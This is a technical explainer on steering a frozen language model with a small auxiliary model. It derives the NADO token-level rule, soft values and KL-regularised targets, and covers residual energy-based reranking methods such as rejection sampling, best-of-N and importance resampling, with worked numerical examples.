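# Steering a frozen language model with a small auxiliary model: NADO and residual energy-based decoding

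## How a second model can change what a frozen language model writes

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, called the attribute, such as a formal register, a given set of words or the absence of insults. One family of methods keeps the language model, called the base model, frozen, so its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) do not change. These methods add a second, usually much smaller model, called the auxiliary model, whose scores shift the probabilities used to generate the text towards the attribute.

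### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the prefix, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give its usual form, with zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for a setting called temperature:

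P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%; at T = 0.5 the first token's share rises to 87%. In sampling, the decoder (the program that runs the model) draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. Many decoders first discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

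Adding a constant to a token's logit multiplies that token's weight. In the example, adding 1 to the second token's logit multiplies its weight by 2.72, which gives the first and second tokens the same probability, 47%. Token-level steering requires choosing good values to add to the logits.

### Why a property of the whole text is hard to impose

Choosing them well is difficult because the attribute belongs to the finished text, while the decoder picks one token at a time. An oracle, written C, is a rule or classifier that returns 1 if a finished text has the attribute and 0 otherwise. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses a keyword checker as the oracle for one task and a trained formality classifier for another. Neither is reliable on half a sentence, because a missing keyword may still appear and a formal opening may be followed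 by informal language.

Rules such as poetic metre are easier to enforce. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call them "prefix-checkable" because a decoder can enforce them by never choosing a word that immediately breaks them. Topic and formality cannot be checked this way, and looking ahead helps even with verse. In one of their examples, the system had to end a line with a rhyme for "fear" on exactly the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have been a reasonable next word, but the system generated "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

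Knowing the success probability R would be enough to make each choice. R is the chance that the base model, continuing from a given prefix, produces a text the oracle accepts. Computing R exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so in practice an auxiliary model has to estimate it.

Rejection sampling, a brute-force alternative, generates whole texts and discards those the oracle rejects. It is exact and takes 1/R attempts on average, where R is the probability that the oracle accepts a text. Whether this is practical depends on the attribute. Yang and Klein asked GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, to complete couplets from 154 opening lines by Shakespeare with the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending. It succeeded on none of them without steering and on 44% with their token-level steering. For toxicity, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, drew 25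 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts from GPT-2 Large and found at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 3% of continuations would be toxic, and replacing them would take little extra computation.

### Four places to intervene

The easiest place to intervene is the prompt, because this requires only the ability to send text, which every commercial service allows. Meng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that prompt-based methods usually gave weaker control. That is probably no longer true of today's instruction-following models for common attributes such as formality, but a prompt still doesn't guarantee that the output will follow it.

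A developer can instead fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on texts that have the attribute. This requires access to the weights (or a provider willing to train them), suitable data and enough computing power. A frozen model can't be fine-tuned during steering, but it can be fine-tuned beforehand. For their keyword tasks, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on texts of the right kind before freezing it.

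To intervene in the next-token probabilities, the decoder combines the base model's logits with the auxiliary model's scores at every step. The auxiliary model must be a prefix scorer, meaning that it can score partial texts. The decoder needs control over which token comes next and needs the base model's probabilities for at least the most likely tokens, but not for the full vocabulary. Yang and Klein considered only the top 200 tokens. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which at the time returned the top 100 log-probabilities, and cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 11%.

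That experiment would be hard to repeat on a leading commercial model now. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, return log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never returned any, and Google returns the top 20. However, a user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that these Gemini models return none.

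According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can still add a bias between -100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens on models that support it. The bias is set once per request, so it can ban a word but cannot react to what the model has generated so far. Developers could update the bias by requesting one token at a time if they could supply the beginning of the reply themselves, but O'Reilly notes that they usually cannot. In practice, token-level steering is therefore a method for models whose weights developers can download.

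After prompting, selecting among finished texts requires the least access to the base model. The developer samples several complete texts, scores each one, and either keeps the best or draws one at random with the scores as weights. The auxiliary model is a sequence scorer, so it only has to judge complete texts. OpenAI lets a developer request up to 128 completions of one prompt and charges for the tokens in all of them. Selection can only find texts that the base model already produces.

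### Energy, its normalising constant and KL divergence

Sequence scorers often assign a whole text a number E, called its energy. The text's probability is proportional to exp(-E), so lower energy means higher probability. The scoring function can take in the entire text at once and does not have to output probabilities, which lets *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) use a classifier's scores. Dividing each weight exp(-E) by the sum of the weights over all possible texts gives a probability. This sum is the normalising constant Z, or partition function.

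A residual energy-based model multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by exp(-E), so the energy E has to represent only the correction. For example, a base model might produce only two replies, a curt one with probability 0.8 and a courteous one with probability 0.2. If the curt reply has an energy of 1.39, its weight falls to about 0.2, because exp(-1.39) is about a quarter. If the courteous reply has an energy of 0, its weight stays at 0.2. Dividing both weights by their sum, Z = 0.4, gives each reply a probability of one half.

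Nobody can compute that sum for real text. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) generated 40 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,096, which gives roughly 10¹⁸⁸ possible texts. An ordinary language model avoids this by normalising one token at a time, over 50,096 terms. Energy methods can avoid computing Z because it cancels in the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so the energies are enough for choosing among a batch of samples.

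The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far such a correction has moved the output. For a steered distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

summed over all texts x. In the toy case this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical distributions give 0. The order matters: KL(p‖q) is about 0.19 here, and it becomes infinite as soon as q rules out a text that p allows. Good steering raises the share of texts with the attribute at a small cost in divergence, because whatever the base model did well lies in p.

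### Four measures that recur in the results

- BLEU scores how many short word sequences in the output, usually of one to four words, also occur in human reference texts; higher is closer.
- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model gives to a text. Deng and colleagues read it as the average number of tokens between which the model is uncertain, so lower means more predictable.
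- Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of words; a low value points to repetition.
- Coverage is the share of required words that appear in the output.

All four are proxies: in Yang and Klein's test Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 334, against 44 for GPT-2's.

### From energy-based models to NADO

The idea of correcting a fixed language model with a score for the whole sequence predates large language models. Deng and colleagues trace the residual form to Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2001 and to later work on speech recognition. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, follows this work through to controlled generation. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, tested the approach on strings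 of 30 random bits that all contained a fixed pattern. They trained a base model, froze it and multiplied its probabilities by a factor that depended on features of the whole string, including whether the pattern was present. This made the constraint easy to state, but to sample from the result they had to train another sequential model to imitate it. With only 500 training strings, that model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the base model did. With 20,000, the advantage almost disappeared because the base model had already learned the pattern on its own.

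Between 2019 and 2021, several methods applied this approach to GPT-2. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), used the gradients of attribute classifiers with about a thousand parameters to shift the base model's internal activations before each token. The method worked but was slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured it at 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 for the unsteered model and 0.095 for their own method, GeDi, in which a model with 345 million parameters reweights the token probabilities of one with 1.5 billion. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute. DExperts adds the difference between the logits of two small models, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable text. Meng and colleagues objected that the data used to train such auxiliary models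 differ from what the base model generates. Their NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle (NADO), published in 2022, instead learns from the base model's own samples, labelled by the oracle.

Researchers had three reasons to freeze the base model. The first was cost. Liu and colleagues considered fine-tuning the largest models increasingly unaffordable for most researchers. The second was forgetting, the loss of abilities that the new training data do not exercise. Krause and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on movie reviews turned unrelated prompts into movie reviews. When they used the same model only to guide GPT-2, it controlled the tone without changing the subject. The third was that companies had begun to offer their best models only as a service, though this argument is weaker now that the services expose so few of the probabilities these methods need.

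The argument about compute has also changed. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat fine-tuning and selection at inference time as two ways to apply the same combined energy. Fine-tuning requires extra computation during training, while selection requires it for every input. Frozen models remain in use despite this tradeoff. *CoGate* (2026), which steers code generation away from security flaws, calls the approach well established, and *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) trains a separate policy to select tokens over a frozen model.

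A developer who wants formal output from a frozen translation model must first decide what distribution the output should follow and work out what that implies for each token. The developer must also decide whether it is enough to score finished translations or whether the auxiliary model must guide every word. Guiding every word requires training examples, which are hard to obtain when the base model hardly ever produces a formal sentence. A pair of small language models or a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, might provide the guidance with less trouble. The most important decoder setting is the steering strength, which determines how heavily the auxiliary model's scores are weighted relative to the base model's. The developer can tell whether fine-tuning would have been the better choice only after measuring both formality and translation quality.

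## Stating the target distribution and splitting it into token-level weights

A developer seeking formal output from a frozen translation model usually wants to rule out informal sentences and otherwise change the model's output as little as possible. These two requirements determine a single distribution over finished texts, which in turn determines the weight of every next token. Both the distribution and the weights can be derived algebraically before anyone trains an auxiliary model.

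### The nearest distribution that never fails

For an oracle C that answers yes or no, the target distribution is

q*(y) = p(y) C(y) / R

Here y is a finished text, and R without a prefix is the success probability before the first token. Rejected texts get probability 0. Each accepted text gets its base-model probability divided by R, which brings the total back to 1. The result is the base model's distribution conditioned on the oracle accepting, so rejection sampling already draws from it.

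In the toy example used throughout, the base model starts with token a (say, "Hey") with probability 0.8 and with token b ("Good") with probability 0.2. After a, it goes on to produce a text the oracle accepts 10% of the time; after b, it does so 60% of the time. Accepted texts that start with a therefore have a total probability of 0.08, and those that start with b have 0.12, so R is 0.20. Multiplying by 1/R = 5 gives the target's probabilities for the first token, which are 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b.

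Plenty of other distributions never fail. As Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out, a model that always returns the same acceptable sentence would also qualify. Their reason for choosing q* is that it is the closest to p, and the proof is short. Take any distribution q that gives probability only to accepted texts. On those texts q*(y) = p(y)/R, so ln(q/p) = ln(q/q*) − ln R. Averaging over texts drawn from q gives

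KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − ln R

The term −ln R is the same for every q, and KL(q‖q*) is 0 when q equals q* and positive otherwise. So q* is the unique minimiser, and its KL divergence from the base model is −ln R. In the example this is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

The alternatives are farther from p. A system that always starts with b and then continues acceptably is 2.12 nats away. One that keeps the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the first token, and only afterwards forces an acceptable ending, is 1.94 nats away. This second design is common in practice because decoders that block forbidden words as they come up work this way. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning "malaria". The target distribution makes a prefix such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, whereas a word filter lets the model write the prefix and then forces a different ending.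 A similar problem arises when a word is required. If the decoder only prevents the text from ending until the word has appeared, the early tokens do nothing to prepare for it. Kim and colleagues also tested this heuristic and found it a poor approximation to q*.

The distance −ln R is also the logarithm of the average number of attempts that rejection sampling needs, which is five in the example. The distance is 0.03 nats for an attribute that the base model already shows 97% of the time, and 6.9 nats for one that it shows once in a thousand texts. No auxiliary model can get below this distance without letting some failures through.

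q* preserves the base model's relative probabilities among accepted texts. If the base model assigns 100 times more probability to a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America than to one saying Africa, and both sentences pass the oracle, the ratio stays at 100. Kim and colleagues see this as the main attraction of q*, since steering preserves the model's knowledge. It also preserves the base model's mistakes, unless the oracle checks for them. Meng and colleagues show a Spanish source sentence full of hesitations that the unsteered translator renders as "you're—you're your husband playing like a band". Their formality-steered version still contains "you're—you're your husband playing", which they attribute to its following the base model's distribution.

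### The direction of the divergence

Meng and colleagues define the target as the distribution q that minimises KL(p‖q), where p is the base model. Read literally, this definition does not select a distribution. The divergence is infinite whenever q rules out a text that p allows, so it is infinite for every q that never fails.

Meng and colleagues' closed form is nevertheless pC/R, the minimiser of KL(q‖p). One can justify their wording with a limit. If the developer tolerates a small share of failures, both divergences are finite and have the same minimiser, which preserves relative probabilities among accepted texts and among rejected ones. As the tolerated share approaches zero, this minimiser approaches q* and KL(p‖q) grows without bound. In the example, KL(p‖q) is 3.2 nats at 1% failures and 10.6 at one in a million, while KL(q‖p) approaches 1.61.

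None of the paper's later results depend on the slip, because they all start from the closed form, but it matters when reporting how far steering has moved a model. The useful measure is KL(q‖p), estimated from the steered model's samples. The reverse, KL(p‖q), is estimated from the base model's samples and mostly measures how close to zero the steered model has pushed the probability of texts it was supposed to avoid.

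### From whole texts to the next token

A decoder needs probabilities for tokens. Write h for a prefix, v for a candidate next token and hv for the prefix with v added. To find how often q* produces texts that begin with h, add up q* over all of them. Of the base model's probability for that prefix, p(h), the share R(h) goes on to succeed, so the sum is p(h) R(h) / R. The same reasoning gives p(hv) R(hv) / R for the longer prefix. Dividing the second sum by the first leaves

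q*(v | h) = p(v | h) · R(hv) / R(h)

For the first token of the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4 for a and 0.2 × 0.6/0.2 = 0.6 for b, as before.

No other next-token rule produces q*, as Meng and colleagues prove by induction over the length of the text. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show more generally that the chain rule of probability matches distributions over whole texts one-to-one with sets of next-token distributions, which implies the same result for q*.

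The rule works because the intermediate values of R cancel when its ratios are multiplied along a whole text. Each value appears once as a numerator and once, at the next step, as a denominator. This leaves the value at the end, R(y), divided by the value at the start, R. At the end there is nothing left to predict, so R(y) equals C(y) and the product is C(y)/R. In the example, a successful text that starts with a has its probability halved at the first token and then multiplied by 10 over the rest. A successful text that starts with b has its probability tripled and then multiplied by 1.67, so the total factor is 5 in both cases.

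The decoder adds ln R(hv) to each candidate's logit, which is −2.30 for a and −0.51 for b. It can ignore R(h) because R(h) is the same for every candidate, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. The formula is also Bayes' rule, which Yang and Klein had already used for FUDGE. In NADO, R refers to the base model's own continuations.

The success probabilities of neighbouring prefixes are tied together. The chance of success from h is the average of the chances one token later, weighted by how likely the base model is to take each step:

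R(h) = Σᵥ p(v | h) R(hv)

This is forward consistency. In the example, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. It is a Bellman equation from dynamic programming, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Here the state is a prefix, and its value is the probability that the base model succeeds from there without steering. Dividing both sides by R(h) shows that the equation holds exactly when the steered probabilities add up to 1.

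A learned estimate may violate the equation. Suppose an auxiliary model gave the correct values after a and b but a value of 0.3 at the start. The steered probabilities would be 0.27 and 0.40, which sum to 0.67. The decoder can rescale them, which is harmless for a single step. Over a whole text, however, the rescaling factors vary from prefix to prefix and do not cancel, so accepted texts no longer all get the same multiplier. Meng and colleagues therefore add a penalty for inconsistency to the training loss. They also prove a tighter error bound for auxiliary models that satisfy the equation.

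### What makes R hard to compute

The derivation reduces steering to a single unknown function, but that function can be very hard to compute. According to Blondel and colleagues, converting a whole-text score exactly into next-token scores takes V^T operations, for a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of length T. The reverse conversion takes only about V × T.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find), there are fast base models and oracles for which no fast next-token model reproduces q*. In their construction, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the oracle quickly checks the solution. Under q*, a puzzle can appear only if it has a solution. Anyone with an exact next-token model could therefore tell whether a puzzle is solvable from the probability the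 model gives to the puzzle's text, and nobody knows a fast way to decide solvability.

This is a worst case, and formality is presumably much easier to handle than logic puzzles. Some constraints are trivial. To require a particular opening, one supplies it and lets the model continue. Kim and colleagues also note that word constraints have exact solutions when the base model has finitely many states, such as an n-gram model, which looks only at the last few words. They know of no comparable method for neural language models, even for banning or requiring a single word.

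With an estimated R, compliance is also no longer guaranteed. The exact R is 0 for any prefix that cannot lead to success, so the rule blocks that prefix. A neural network that outputs a probability through a sigmoid or a softmax can come close to 0 but not reach it, so some failures remain possible. Kim and colleagues conclude that strict compliance needs a final check that discards texts that fail.

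### Asking for the attribute only some of the time

A hard constraint is too strict when a developer wants only 80% of replies to be formal, or doesn't trust the classifier enough to exclude texts entirely on its basis. Let s be the desired probability of the attribute. The nearest distribution to p that meets this target multiplies the probability of each accepted text by s/R and that of each rejected text by (1 − s)/(1 − R). In the example, these multipliers are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

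| Texts | Base model | Hard constraint | 80% constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a, accepted | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Start with a, rejected | 0.72 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Start with b, accepted | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Start with b, rejected | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |

The first token now splits evenly, with 0.50 for a and 0.50 for b. To get this from the token rule, replace R(h) everywhere by the average multiplier of the texts that follow the prefix:

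W(h) = (s/R) · R(h) + ((1 − s)/(1 − R)) · (1 − R(h))

The expected weight is 4 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.625 after a, 2.5 after b, and 1 at the start. The steered probabilities are therefore 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for a and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 for b. Meng and colleagues derive this formula but test only hard constraints.

The divergence from the base model is s ln(s/R) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − R)), which is 0.83 nats here, compared with 1.61 for the hard constraint. Nearly half of the hard constraint's divergence therefore comes from raising compliance from 80% to 100%.

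Because R depends on the prompt, the formula imposes the share separately for each prompt. It also imposes the share exactly, so if a prompt already yields formal replies 95% of the time, asking for 80% makes the model *less* formal. A developer who wants at least 80% can leave such prompts unsteered.

### Graded rewards and the soft value

Many attributes come in degrees. In that case a reward function r(y) gives each finished text a number, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, and the developer has to decide how much divergence a unit of reward is worth. The exchange rate is a positive number β in the objective

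E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q. The distribution with the highest value is

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(r(y)/β)]

Call this distribution q_β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in a form that is easy to check. Taking logarithms of the formula for q_β gives r(y) = β ln(q_β(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(q‖q_β) for any q. As in the proof for the yes/no oracle, this is a constant minus a divergence, so it is largest when q = q_β.

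This is a residual energy-based model with energy E(y) = −r(y)/β. The yes/no oracle fits the same form if accepted texts have energy 0 and rejected ones have infinite energy.

The counterpart of the success probability is the soft value of a prefix,

V(h) = β ln E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | h]

where the average runs over the base model's continuations of h. Everything derived for R carries over with exp(V(h)/β) in its place. The token rule becomes

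q(v | h) = p(v | h) exp((V(hv) − V(h))/β)

and the decoder adds V(hv)/β to each logit. Forward consistency becomes exp(V(h)/β) = Σᵥ p(v | h) exp(V(hv)/β), which the reinforcement learning literature calls the soft Bellman equation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, start from this equation and unroll it over the remaining tokens to reach the formula for V, and *PITA* (2025) contains a similar proof by induction. Blondel and colleagues show that for text the equation needs no reinforcement learning at all, since it already follows from the chain rule of probability.

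With a reward of 1 for accepted texts and 0 for rejected ones, the graded form reproduces the soft constraint, multiplying the odds of acceptance by exp(1/β). The 80% constraint multiplied them by 4/0.25 = 16, so it corresponds to β = 1/ln 16, or about 0.36. With several prompts, fixing β is no longer equivalent to fixing the accepted share. A fixed β multiplies the odds by the same factor for every prompt, so the resulting share varies. At β = 0.36, a prompt whose replies are formal half the time ends up at 94%, while one that starts at 2% reaches only 25%. Fixing the share requires the largest factor for prompts where formal replies are rarest, which is also where the base model's formal replies are likely to be strangest.

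Dai and Du note that the target distribution for yes/no rewards approaches q* as β approaches 0. With graded rewards, the same limit is less attractive because it puts all the probability on the highest-scoring texts. For a learned formality classifier, those might be odd texts that it mistakenly scores as very formal.

One scorer can serve every setting. With a yes/no oracle, exp(V(h)/β) equals 1 − R(h) + R(h) exp(1/β), so an estimate of R is enough for any β. For graded rewards, Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards from a prefix and compute V from it afterwards. (Raising R to a power, the usual way to adjust steering strength, is a different operation and generally leads to a different distribution.)

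### Why the average reward is the wrong weight

The soft value is computed from the average of exponentiated rewards, so it can differ from the average reward that the base model earns from a prefix. Suppose that β is 0.25 and that, after some token, the base model ends with reward 0 or reward 1 equally often. The average reward is 0.5, but the soft value is 0.25 × ln((1 + e⁴)/2), or about 0.83.

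The gap arises because the average reward is what we would expect if steering stopped after this token, but steering continues. Under q_β, the good ending has e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of the bad one, so the steered model reaches it 98% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.98, and subtracting the objective's divergence penalty of 0.15 leaves 0.83.

If a rival token, equally likely under the base model, guarantees a reward of 0.6, a decoder guided by average rewards chooses the gamble 40% of the time, while one guided by soft values chooses it 72% of the time. The two-token example shows an error in the opposite direction. With β = 0.1, the graded target is almost identical to q* and starts with b 60% of the time. Putting the average rewards 0.1 and 0.6 into the exponent instead makes the decoder start with b 97% of the time, so it rarely produces the acceptable texts that start with a. With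 a yes/no oracle, then, multiplying the base model's token probabilities by the average reward R gives exactly the right weights, but using R as an exponent does not.

Zhou and colleagues raise this objection against two earlier methods, one of them from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). They argue that guidance by the average reward does not always solve the KL-regularised problem, and they construct small cases where it fails. Zhang reaches a compatible conclusion about training targets. Token-level targets built from average rewards multiply to the whole-text target only if their accumulated normalising factors are the same for every text, whereas targets built from soft values always multiply to it.

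It is less clear how much this matters on real tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy than both earlier methods at a smaller divergence from the base model. But their method also collects new data during training and uses a different loss, so the soft value may explain only part of the improvement. On an artificial path-finding task, the average-reward method did about as well as theirs.

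### The link to reinforcement learning

Developers also commonly use the objective E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p) to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own outputs to earn a higher reward. The KL term keeps the model near the one it started from, which serves as p. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the exponential form of the best solution follows from the objective itself, whichever training algorithm is used. A frozen model steered with exact soft values and a perfectly fine-tuned model would therefore produce the same distribution. Blondel and colleagues accordingly describe reinforcement learning as distilling an energy-based model into an ordinary next-token model. In practice, steering and fine-tuning introduce different approximation errors.

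The KL term is essential because, as Parshakova and colleagues observe, maximising reward alone tends to put all the probability on a few sequences. With a yes/no oracle for formality, for example, a model that always outputs the same formal sentence would get the maximum reward.

The divergence term also limits the damage from a faulty reward. Since q_β does at least as well on the objective as p, its gain in average reward must be at least β times its divergence from p. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence therefore cannot exceed 1/β, or 4 nats at β = 0.25. This bound is loose, but it holds however inaccurate the classifier is.

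The equivalence also works in reverse. For a perfectly fine-tuned model, the log-ratio ln(q(v | h)/p(v | h)) at each token equals (V(hv) − V(h))/β, so comparing it with the original model gives token-level guidance without a separate scorer. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives this identity for the optimal model of some reward, but warns that a model merely conditioned on extra text need not be optimal for any reward, and that its log-ratios need not add up to a reward.

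All of this assumes that the chosen token determines the next state. This is true of plain text, where the decoder only appends the token, but it can fail when a model calls tools such as a search engine. Dai and Du point out that with random transitions, the whole-sequence formula also reweights the transitions towards favourable outcomes. It would raise the probability that a given search returns favourable results, which the choice of tokens cannot change. The token-level rule then needs a different soft value that averages over the tool's possible results, weighted by their actual probabilities.

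Blondel and colleagues checked the equivalence for plain text on synthetic models small enough for Z to be computed exactly. They fitted an energy model that scores whole sequences and an ordinary next-token model to the same data. Both reached the same minimum loss, and the soft-value correction converted one model's scores into the other's. They do not expect large models to match as closely, because a next-token model must score the current token and estimate the value of every possible future from the prefix alone, while a whole-sequence model has the finished text as input.

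## Scoring finished texts with a residual energy-based model

A sequence scorer avoids estimating R for unfinished texts, which is the hard part of the token rule. It needs neither logits nor training on partial texts, so it is the simplest option to try first.

### Rejection sampling

With a yes/no oracle, rejection sampling draws exactly from the target distribution q* and takes 1/R draws on average. Some runs take many more, so a service with a time limit has to allow for more than the average.

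| R | Average draws | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one accepted text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of rejected samples for rules that a prefix can already break, such as the grammar of a programming language. The decoder stores every prefix known to be invalid and subtracts its probability from later draws. The samples still follow q* exactly, and the acceptance rate can only rise. The method doesn't help with formality, because a classifier that scores whole texts can't establish that every continuation of a prefix will fail.

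Rejection sampling also works with graded rewards if they have a known maximum. For rewards between 0 and 1, the decoder accepts a text with probability exp((r − 1)/β). At β = 0.25, it accepts every text with reward 1 and about 14% of texts with reward 0.5. The energy from a neural network usually has no known minimum, so no constant is certain to keep every acceptance probability at or below 1. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) chooses a constant anyway and caps the probability at 1. Texts whose uncapped probability exceeds 1 then appear too rarely. A larger constant reduces this error but requires more draws.

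### Best-of-N

Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance and returns the text with the highest score. With a yes/no oracle and ties broken at random, it samples exactly from the previous section's soft-constraint distribution, with accepted share s = 1 − (1 − R)^N. Seven draws give 79% compliance at R = 0.2, but 64 draws give only 6% at R = 0.001.

If scores are graded and have no ties, best-of-N multiplies a text's probability by N u^(N−1), where u is the share of the base model's outputs that score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected texts gives a KL divergence from the base model of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.17 nats for N = 64 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. The divergence grows slowly with N, but best-of-N concentrates probability on the highest-scoring texts, where a classifier's mistakes do the most damage.

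*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) measured this damage on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. It used base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, selected answers with four reward models, and increased N from 1 to 1,024. Accuracy first improved, but typically fell at large N even as the reward model's score kept rising. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and at most 48 draws.

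The usual remedy is soft best-of-N, which samples one of the candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This approximates the KL-regularised target, but in Hsu and colleagues' experiments its accuracy also fell at large N. Weights that grow only linearly with the reward prevented the fall, but accuracy then stopped improving early. Their method moves between exponential and linear weights for each prompt, depending on how the highest scores are distributed. A simpler precaution is to choose N on held-out prompts, using human judgements or a different classifier from the one that selects the candidate.

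### Learning an energy from human text

In these methods, the developer already has a scorer. Deng and colleagues trained one to measure how closely text resembles human writing, so their method aims to improve a base model's text in general rather than control a property such as formality. The model has the residual form p(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z, where p is the frozen base model.

The energy network is a transformer, like the base model. It reads the prompt and the finished continuation, averages its internal representations over all positions and converts the average into one number. Because the text is complete, the network can be bidirectional, interpreting each word using the words on both sides. The researchers could therefore start from BERT or RoBERTa, two pretrained bidirectional models that are good at analysing text but not designed to generate it from left to right.

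Maximum-likelihood training would require samples from the combined model at every step, which takes too much computation. Deng and colleagues instead used noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training a classifier to distinguish real data from samples of a known distribution. Here the real data are human continuations of a prompt, and the samples come from the base model. The classifier gives a text x the probability 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) of being human-written, so training lowers the energy of human texts and raises that of generated ones. Because the base model is frozen, the researchers could generate its samples in advance. They made 16 continuations per prompt for a news corpus and 128 for a smaller corpus of books.

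The best possible classifier reveals the ratio of the two distributions. Let h(x) be the probability of a text in human writing, and suppose training uses equal numbers of human and generated texts. When x appears, it is human with probability h(x)/(h(x) + p(x)). Setting this equal to the classifier's output gives

exp(−E(x)) = h(x)/p(x)

If a text is four times as common in human writing as in the base model's output, the classifier should give it an 80% probability of being human, and its energy should be −ln 4, or about −1.39. Multiplying the base model's probability p by the ratio h/p gives h, the text's probability in human writing, so a perfectly trained model reproduces the distribution of human writing and Z equals 1. This requires the base model to give nonzero probability to every text that humans write. A real network doesn't reach this optimum, so Z has to be estimated whenever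 normalized probabilities are needed.

### Drawing and resampling

Generation doesn't need Z because it uses importance resampling. The decoder draws n candidates from the base model, computes their energies and selects one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Soft best-of-N does the same with a reward in place of the negative energy.

Suppose four candidates have energies 0, 1, 1 and 3. Their weights are 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.79, gives selection probabilities of 0.56, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.03. The weights do not include the base model's probabilities because the candidates were already sampled from the base model.

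The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, or 3.19/1.27 = 2.5 here, so the four candidates are equivalent to about two and a half equally weighted ones. A fifth candidate with energy −4 would be selected 97% of the time and would cut the effective sample size to 1.07. A value this close to 1 suggests that the base model rarely produces low-energy texts, and that another batch might lead to a very different choice.

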